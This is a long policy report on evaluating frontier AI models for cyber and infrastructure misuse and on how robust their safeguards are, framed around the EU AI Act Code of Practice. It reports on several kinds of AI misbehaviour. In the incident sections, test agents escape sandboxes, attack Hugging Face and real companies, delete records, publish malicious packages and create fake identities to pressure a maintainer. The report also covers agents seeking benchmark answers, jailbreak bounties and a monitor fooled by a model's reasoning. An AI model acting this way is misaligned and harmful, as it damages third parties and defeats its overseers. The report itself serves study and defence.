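Despite its name, Zero Energy does not test attacks on a plant. The perfect scores on it are still relevant to infrastructure, because an attacker often has to cross a company's office network before reaching its plant.

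### The simulated water plant

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, used Claude to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant for defensive purposes. After a real attack, defenders usually receive only a written description of it and must rebuild the attack before they can check whether their new protections would stop it.

PNNL's researchers built an agent that turns such a description into a working reconstruction of the attack. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), the agent took three hours to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps, which would typically take weeks. The agent then runs the attack against the target in an offline environment, and defenders can improve their protections and test them again.

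Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* adds that the researchers did the work in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, a model well behind today's best. In one run, a tool the researchers had supplied failed, and Claude used another known technique instead.

Neither organisation gives the number of runs or a success rate. PNNL estimated the time saved, since nobody timed a team doing the same work without the model. The agent had a description of the attack and tools made by specialists, so the study shows that a model can speed up experts who already know what they want to do. Anthropic calls it a proof of concept for defenders and does not conclude that Claude could plan such an attack alone or damage a real plant.

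### Tests on real controllers

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by researchers in China and the UK, is the most detailed public study of physical effects. The researchers connected four commercial controllers to computer simulations of four industrial processes, such as regulating the level in a tank. Five models each attempted all 16 combinations of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

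The model started with a network connection to the controller, a description of the process and a harmful goal, and had to work out the rest. A run succeeded only if the simulated process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds. A program judged this from independent records, not from the model's own account.

| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
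| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Changed a value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Disturbed the process briefly | 115 |
| Kept it in the harmful state | 75 |

Almost every model that could read the controller's data also made a consequential change. Only 55% of the runs with such a change achieved the physical goal, so a test that counted the change as success would have made the success rate look nearly twice as high.

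GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models had between 5 and 15 successes. It succeeded at least once on each of the 16 combinations, but in all three attempts on only nine of them. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the models more information about the process. Among runs that changed a relevant value, the share that reached the goal rose from 44% to 64%. Testers therefore have to decide how much the attacker in their scenario would know about the plant.

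Zhou and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar equipment and missing documentation slow models down but do not provide lasting protection. They make no claim about damage to a real plant. The models they tested did not have to break in first, no operators responded, and each test involved a single controller.

### Substations and attack plans

*CritBench* covers electricity substations, the sites where grid companies switch and transform power. Of its 81 tasks, 30 involve configuration files, 30 involve recorded network traffic, and 21 require the model to act on simulated devices. Keppler and colleagues tested five models three times each. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 86.4% overall, and the smallest model scored 43.3%.

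The models read files well but struggled to change live systems unless they had specialised tools. With those tools, GPT-5.1's score on the live tasks rose from 60.1% to 98.1%, and the score of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, rose from 25.5% to 82.4%. A provider that tested its model without such tools could badly underestimate what a well-prepared attacker could do with it. However, the test checks whether a device's recorded state has changed and does not simulate the flow of electricity, so a high score does not mean the model could cause a blackout.

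The security company Frenos tested planning instead of action. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked for the steps to particular goals. The models made 2,520 attempts at complete plans. Sabin reports that three models succeeded about 90% of the time, but three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time.

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the low scores came from refusals, weaker ability or the simple set-up, which a co-founder said might have held the models back. A good written plan is also weaker evidence than a successful run, especially since many runs in *PLCBench* failed at the physical stage.

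### What a realistic test needs

A realistic test needs a simulated process that responds to commands as real equipment would. Engineers from the sector must specify which conditions would be dangerous, how long they would have to last and what the plant's staff would do in the meantime. Testers must also keep the model away from working plants, because an incident like the one that made AISI pause its tests could interrupt the water supply if it happened at a waterworks.

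Replacing physical controllers with software makes tests cheaper but can distort the result. When Zhou and colleagues used software controllers with one communication method for every process, all 60 runs changed a relevant value, compared with 57% on the physical controllers. Among the runs that got that far, success rates were similar, at 50% and 55% respectively. A software version may therefore be adequate for studying physical effects, even if it makes the earlier stages too easy.

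Few organisations have suitable facilities. PNNL (2024) says the platforms it manages for the US cybersecurity agency include scale models of a water treatment plant, a freight rail yard and a hydroelectric dam. Anthropic acknowledges that an AI company could not have provided such a realistic environment alone. European providers would probably need a similar partner.

Those who can run these tests have reasons not to publish the results. A detailed report could serve as instructions for an attack, so Zhou and colleagues withheld the successful commands and complete records of the attacks on physical controllers. PNNL notes that a company that has paid tens of thousands of dollars to reconstruct an attack has little incentive to share the details. Results from tests on a replica of a particular plant could also reveal the real plant's weaknesses.

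These are good reasons to keep methods secret, but they hardly apply to a model's name, the number of runs or the success rate. Frenos left out the models' names, which made its results much less useful to regulators without an obvious gain in security.

### Two other sets of rules

The AI Act's list of high-risk AI systems also includes those intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. One example is a system that monitors water pressure to protect the network. Its provider must show, among other things, that it is accurate, robust and open to human oversight.

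The high-risk rules mainly address the risk that a tool an operator has chosen to install might fail. Adversarial testing under Article 55 examines what a general-purpose model could do, including when an outsider uses it to attack a plant that has never used AI.

Operators have their own duties under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law. Energy companies, water suppliers, hospitals and other organisations within its scope must manage risks to their networks and report significant incidents to national authorities. When a grid company hires people to break into its own systems, it tests its defences but learns little about any particular AI model.

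All three sets of rules can apply at once. If an electricity company installs a safety system built on a model with systemic risk, the system's provider must meet the duties for high-risk systems, the company must protect its network, and the model's provider must still test for misuse. Evidence that the safety system works reliably would not help the model's provider show that criminals cannot use the same model to attack another grid.

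### Could a provider call this risk acceptable?

The provider of a leading model would struggle to argue that the model lacks the ability to attack infrastructure, because the public evidence suggests otherwise. Mythos Preview has completed an industrial range, and GPT-5.5 reached its physical goal in 79% of runs on real controllers. Both models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which is much better at breaking into networks. These results do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra could shut down a power grid, but its provider could hardly cite them as evidence that it lacks this ability.

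The argument is better for weaker models, although a low average can be misleading. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in only 5 of 48 runs on the controllers, but all five successes were among the nine runs on three of the 16 combinations. That five-in-nine rate is somewhat inflated because it leaves out the combinations where the model always failed. Still, an attacker who can choose among many plants will look for the ones that suit the model.

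A provider might instead argue that attackers lack the engineering knowledge to do physical damage, which is the theme of Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Some evidence supports this. Cybersecurity Dive reported that researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to help exploit a controller in a laboratory and found that significant hurdles remained without human guidance.

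But models can supply part of that knowledge. Attackers used Claude in an attempt to take over a Mexican water utility, during a campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the security company Dragos found the model had recognised the industrial systems in an unfamiliar network without being told about them. The models in *PLCBench* likewise worked out much of what they needed by experimenting. Lack of knowledge may be an obstacle today, but a provider should not assume that it will remain one for as long as its model is in use.

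No public study has compared people attacking a simulated plant with and without a model, so nobody outside the companies and governments involved can say how much a model helps. The lack of evidence about expert attackers is especially serious, because states have long targeted infrastructure and their specialists could supply the site knowledge that a model lacks.

The public evidence is therefore too limited to support a claim that a leading model's risk is acceptable because of its limited ability alone. A provider may have better evidence in its Model Report. To be convincing, that evidence would need to come from repeated runs of the current model, with safeguards removed and suitable tools, on a simulated plant where operators respond. Some runs should include a human expert working with the model. A provider without such tests would have to assume that the model can help with a physical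 attack and show that its safeguards stop attackers from getting that help.

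## Testing whether safeguards hold

A provider that cannot show that its model is too weak to help an attacker has to rely on safeguards and test whether they withstand attack. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Appendix 3.3 ties the amount of testing to how much the decision to release the model relies on them. A light check of the filters would be enough for a model that could not break into the hospitals in the earlier example even without safeguards, but if the model could break in every time, the case for release would depend almost entirely on those filters.

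A capability evaluation establishes a minimum for what a model can do, and later discoveries usually only raise it. But the result of a safeguards test can become outdated as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, works across a wide range of harmful requests.

Two versions of one Anthropic model from June 2026 show how much safeguards can affect test results. Claude Mythos 5, tested without safeguards, scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected cyber requests and the system passed them to the older model. An attacker who defeated the classifiers could gain the additional capability seen in Mythos 5. The Code requires a similar comparison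 in the Model Report, between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers bring out the model's full ability.

### Coverage tests and automated attacks

The first question under Appendix 3.3 is whether safeguards work as planned. Testers can check this by giving the filters examples of harmful requests and counting how many they flag. Fable 5.1, released in September, got the maximum score on Anthropic's test of this kind for cyber misuse. The test involves no attacker, so it shows only that the filters recognise the kinds of request their designers expected.

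Providers must also consider whether anyone has circumvented, disabled or subverted the safeguards, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Testing this requires attacking the safeguards, and Anthropic automates part of that work. A helpful-only model acts as the attacker and can call the protected model up to 400 times. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved a harmful goal, such as running ransomware in an isolated environment. In eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Automated attacks are useful for comparing models because every model faces the same attacker, but they may miss attacks that a person would think of.

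### Contracted specialists and government testers

Companies also pay outside specialists to attack their safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one contained only work its policy allows. Six of the other ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four produced one, though not from Fable 5.1 alone, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved much the same. The number of successes could therefore be 11, four or none, depending on how success is defined.

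A second company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it considered usable in an attack. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve either attackers or defenders. It got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others.

Government testers can compare safeguards across companies. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, and those for other harmful content took ten minutes. The time needed also rose from ten minutes to seven hours between models released six months apart. The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it applies only to certain kinds of request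 and to the models with the strongest safeguards.

More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In Davies's data, scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards. By May 2026, a skilled team could still get past these safeguards. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute reports such findings to the developer. AISI says its work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

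### Bounties

A bounty programme pays outsiders for jailbreaks, so a company can draw on many more people than it could employ. In an early trial, Anthropic protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers and gave participants ten forbidden questions. Only detailed answers to all ten counted as a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to win a $15,000 reward. VentureBeat reported that none succeeded.

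Anthropic held a public challenge in February 2025 with eight levels of CBRN questions. 339 people took part, and four teams shared $55,000 after a week. One of those teams passed every level with a universal jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers, which gave it a chance to fix the classifiers before customers depended on them.

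OpenAI has concentrated on biology and chemistry. For ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to ten questions, and $10,000 for a team that needed several prompts. OpenAI (2025) kept the same rewards for the GPT-5 bounty that autumn but required that attempts not set off its moderation system. This made the test more realistic, because a user whose request triggers an alert may lose access to the model.

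OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five. According to *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026 and doubled the top reward. A higher reward may attract better attackers, but it does not show that the safeguards have become stronger.

Participants are not a random sample of possible attackers. OpenAI selects them by name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic also requires an application for its permanent programme, which pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak concerning biological threats. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants get free access to a copy of the company's latest protected model, and the company pays them according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

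Both companies require non-disclosure agreements. Without permission, Anthropic's participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they took part. This secrecy helps keep jailbreaks away from criminals, but it also means the public learns of a success only if the company announces it. OpenAI did not say in its July announcement how many people entered the earlier rounds or whether anyone won.

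### Grading a jailbreak

A jailbreak that produces a textbook explanation is much less serious than one that helps an expert attack a bank. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The score combines four factors:

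- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

If the first factor scores zero, the jailbreak is informational regardless of the others. Otherwise the combined score sets a minimum, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if no quick fix exists or if the model has revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software.

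The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available on the day of assessment. Anthropic gives the example of a user tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. This would have been serious before anyone knew about the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This comparison is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but less suitable for judging whether a model's overall risk is acceptable, because the same jailbreak would seem less serious each time competitors released stronger models. The fixed baselines that companies use for biological thresholds avoid this problem.

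### From a report to a fix

The dispute over Fable 5 showed why a common scale would be useful. Three days after the model's release on 9 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

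Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. The company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. The US administration took it more seriously. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

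Both sides agreed that the researchers had bypassed a filter but disagreed about how much this mattered. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers little or nothing new and would rank at or near the bottom of the draft scale. But Anthropic made the comparison itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that in the same week Anthropic also rejected a hacker's public claim to have jailbroken the model.

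Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure does not show how well the classifier blocks other techniques. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

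Anthropic promises to start preliminary measures against the most serious jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It says it also pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked passwords. Under the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. A universal jailbreak would normally undermine that case if the model's release depended on its filters.

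### The cost in blocked requests

A filter that blocked everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so measuring a filter's strength means little without measuring how much legitimate work it prevents. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. At launch, Fable 5 had blocked almost all biology questions, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported that, according to Anthropic, the system switched to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure combines justified and unjustified blocks, and because it averages across all users, it hides the effect on biologists and security staff.

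Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. For Fable 5.1, the company said its cyber safeguards would interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users may now search for software flaws. This policy change accounts for part of the reduction, so the filters did not necessarily become 60% better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

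After each such change the provider has to attack the safeguards again, since a filter that blocks less may also stop fewer attackers.

### Interpreting a failed attack

Several trials have ended without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Security* (2026) reported this result for a new Anthropic system in January, and the blog XOOMAR reported it for the bounty that preceded Fable 5's launch. The number of hours spent testing is a rough guide to how reassuring these results are.

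If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour of work, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). When they find none, the 95% upper confidence bound on *r* is the rate at which this chance equals 0.05, which is about 3/*T*.

| Trial without a universal jailbreak | Hours | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers | 3,000 | One per 1,000 hours |
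| New Anthropic system, January 2026 | 1,700 | One per 570 hours |
| Fable 5 bounty | 1,000 | One per 330 hours |
| Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs | 74 | One per 25 hours |

Even the longest trial could not rule out a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of attacks. At that rate, 1,000 people who each spent ten hours attacking the released system would find about ten, and a popular model could easily attract that much effort.

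The calculation wrongly treats all hours as equal. The 183 participants in the first trial spent an average of about 16 hours each, and many probably tried the same ideas. Their 3,000 hours may have tested fewer distinct ideas than a much shorter effort by a well-organised team. AISI's testers, who do this work full time, have needed only hours. But many criminals are less skilled than professional red-teamers and would give up sooner.

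A trial that finds no universal jailbreak may still have found narrower ones. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic did not say whether testers had found partial jailbreaks of Fable 5. How much a partial jailbreak matters depends on the scenario. The fraudsters attacking a hospital need help with many different steps, so a jailbreak that works for only one would usually leave them stuck. It could be enough for an expert who lacks one piece of knowledge.

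A failed attack is most informative when the testers were at least as capable as the attackers in the risk scenario, had plenty of time and knew how the safeguards worked. The provider should report those conditions along with any narrower jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the provider should also assume that someone will eventually succeed, and plan how to detect and stop the resulting misuse.

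### Restricted access

Another way to limit misuse is to control who can use a capability. The Code lists access for vetted users as an example safeguard. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to everybody as Fable, with strong filters, and to approved users as Mythos, with fewer filters. It first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for the latest version through separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

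This arrangement lets the company keep strict filters on the public version while giving defenders the model's full ability. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups. Its filters for Fable 5 aimed to block requests that mainly help attackers, such as those involving ransomware or the sabotage of power and water systems. They also aimed to block routine security work that could cause great harm in the wrong hands, including security assessments of industrial control systems. Mythos is meant for approved users who need to do such security work.

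The safeguard then depends on how well the provider vets users. Anthropic says that when it exempts users from its classifiers, it checks whether their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and has good information security. The published attacks on Fable 5.1 tested its filters, so they provide no evidence about these checks. A provider that relies on restricted access should also test its approval process and account security.

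Monitoring can catch some misuse by approved users. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, but some customers in the cyber programme can use Mythos 5.2 without having their data retained until a new monitoring system is ready. These customers already face fewer filters, and if one of them misuses the model, Anthropic will have less evidence for an investigation.

Restricting access can also exclude some defenders. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, although Anthropic was working with the US government to expand access. A European hospital's security team could not have used it, even against an attacker with an equally capable model.

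### Models that anyone can download

None of these arrangements works well for an open-weight model. Filters are separate programs that normally run on the developer's computers, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can choose not to use them. The developer cannot monitor conversations, close an account or vet users, and a fix for a newly discovered jailbreak does not reach copies already downloaded. According to Davies, AISI found in its testing that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

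Developers of open-weight models can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. If a model never learns a dangerous skill, users can't gain access to that skill by removing its safeguards. Measure 5.1 of the Code lists filtering training data as an example, but the case it mentions concerns undesirable behaviour, not dangerous knowledge. The measure also requires providers to consider their release strategy and names "fine-tuning attacks", in which someone retrains a model to weaken its safeguards. A provider of an open-weight model should therefore measure what the model can do after retraining, because attackers can retrain it.

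Filtering training data is likely to be harder for cyber misuse than for biology, because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to keep. The most dangerous biological knowledge may be rarer and easier to separate from useful knowledge. In either field, the provider still has to test what the model can do after filtering, because it may have learned dangerous skills from material that the filter missed.

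## Preventing harm from the tests themselves

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so the test itself can cause harm. Dangerous information may leak, or an agent may act against real people and computers. Fear of leaks has long shaped biological and nuclear testing. The danger from agents became widely known in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed cases.

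### Keeping hazardous material private

A realistic test of weapons knowledge would help an attacker, especially if it included the answers. The simplest precaution is to leave out the most dangerous material, as the Virology Capabilities Test does, or to use a harmless substitute, as the Active Site laboratory trial did. Testers can also keep the questions private, which stops models and human participants from finding the answers online.

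A model's outputs may need more protection than the test questions, since a helpful-only version can produce dangerous material that its testers did not expect. Testers limit who sees the outputs by working in classified settings, as in the US tests of AI models for nuclear risks, or by using non-disclosure agreements, as in the jailbreak bounties. Published reports usually give scores and leave out details an attacker could copy.

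Keeping tests secret makes their mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could spot the faulty grading program in SEC-bench Pro because that program was public. A similar fault in a company's private biology test could go unnoticed for years because nobody outside the company would see the grading.

One compromise is to let a few independent people see everything and say publicly whether the redactions matter. OpenAI did this after its agents attacked another company in July 2026. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR (2026) said that OpenAI invited the team back twice after an initial visit, partly to supply a fuller set of transcripts. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted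 nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Readers still have to trust the investigators, who had less reason than OpenAI to hide bad news.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began experiments with ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but some got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that these agents were looking for the benchmark's answers.

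Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already contained the attack by the time OpenAI detected it and made contact. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, changed its credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

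The escape also undermined the test. If an agent steals the answers, its score no longer measures how well it can write exploits, although the theft is evidence of hacking ability.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the original search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

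All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the security company Irregular. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and neither company had noticed. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

| Model | What it did | Known effects |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than the other cases |
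| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | It took credentials, reached several hundred rows of data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry | 15 real systems ran it, and the model entered a security company's infrastructure |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

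The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected the intrusions.

The original search found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that runs 100,000 tests should expect about four. The rate among runs with internet access may have been much higher, because the total includes every run in which a model could have gained access, whether or not it did.

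### AISI's July test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models, all with the developers' cyber filters disabled. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

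In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer reviewing it. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not fully independent, although calculations of a model's success rate usually assume they are.

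The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Faulty instructions contributed to the misbehavior in some runs by leading the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

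Meta and Google have had similar problems. In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed such a case (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026).

### Whether the models knew the targets were real

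Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It argued that models told they had no internet access could reasonably mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blames faults in the models as well as the set-up. It says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to cause harm to complete a task.

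The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model at different points in its transcript and changed the information it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise a real system.

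The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The internal research model's decision to stop looked encouraging in July, but the model continued the attack in most repeat runs.

AISI's researchers reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5 using simulated versions of their own test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes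 the situation as a simulation.

Because these follow-up experiments necessarily use replicas, a model that calls its environment simulated is correct, and its behaviour may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic is therefore cautious about the apparent improvement in its newer models. In one replica, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 engaged in the same kinds of behaviour about 30% of the time.

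Testers need isolation that works however the model behaves. If false instructions had been the main cause, accurate ones would prevent most incidents. The experiments suggest that accurate instructions help with some models but are not enough for all.

### Safer ways to run the tests

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and wrote new rules for the organisations that run them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers should:

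- isolate the test from the internet by default and check the isolation before every evaluation;
- have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision;
- confirm that the task has a solution within the rules;
- tell the model which targets and actions are off limits;
- monitor the test live and end any run that goes beyond its limits.

The rules also cover wording. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the description becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

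Live monitoring would have shortened several of the incidents, but a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. The company's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably in its tests.

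AISI tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October. OpenAI said its own changes included stronger network protections, regular automated security testing and monitoring of its models' reasoning. In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to limit agents' permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

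Isolation makes some tests less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet. A provider that removes internet access may therefore underestimate what its model can do, and the Code requires testers to match the attackers in their scenario. The provider can restore some realism by copying the necessary tools into the isolated environment beforehand. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default, which seems a sensible balance.

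### Whether providers must report such incidents

No published account of these incidents describes a disruption of critical infrastructure, so the Code's two-day deadline does not apply. The relevant deadline is the five-day one for a serious cybersecurity breach, which starts when a signatory learns that its model was involved.

A breach during a test seems to count, because the European Commission's Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example, since hundreds of agents took part and the targets were another company's working systems. The incidents with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 probably qualify too, although a provider could argue that access to several hundred rows of data was not serious enough.

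Other cases are harder to classify. The AI Act's testing duties apply to models placed on the market, so Anthropic could argue that they do not cover its internal research model. In the AISI case, the maintainer rejected the malicious code, so the most serious attempt was probably not a breach. AISI is not a provider, so any duty to report would fall on Anthropic or OpenAI once that company learned its model was involved.

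Companies that have not signed the Code may have more room to argue that a cybersecurity breach alone is not a serious incident, because the Act's own definition does not list such breaches separately. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment.

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 29 July, the day before the company informed the public. Its announcement mentions notifying Irregular, the affected organisations and the software registry, but no regulator. Anthropic may still have met the deadline, because a company can report to the AI Office confidentially.

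The Commission could not yet impose penalties when the first of these incidents came to light. Since August it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of global turnover, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk noted.

A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident is of little use if nobody looks for incidents. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. The Code's recitals warn that companies may lose or overwrite relevant information before they become aware of an incident, and therefore call on them to keep records in advance. The recitals also state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to search their own logs.

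## Who is qualified to test, and what access they get

Irregular and AISI are among the most experienced testers of AI models for cyber risks, yet models attacked real targets during tests these organisations had designed or run. Experts can make serious mistakes, but testers without expertise may not notice that a result is wrong. The Code therefore sets requirements for the people who run the tests, both the provider's own staff and outsiders.

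### The provider's own team

Under Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's Code, an evaluation team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk it is testing for. The appendix gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
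- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or related work.

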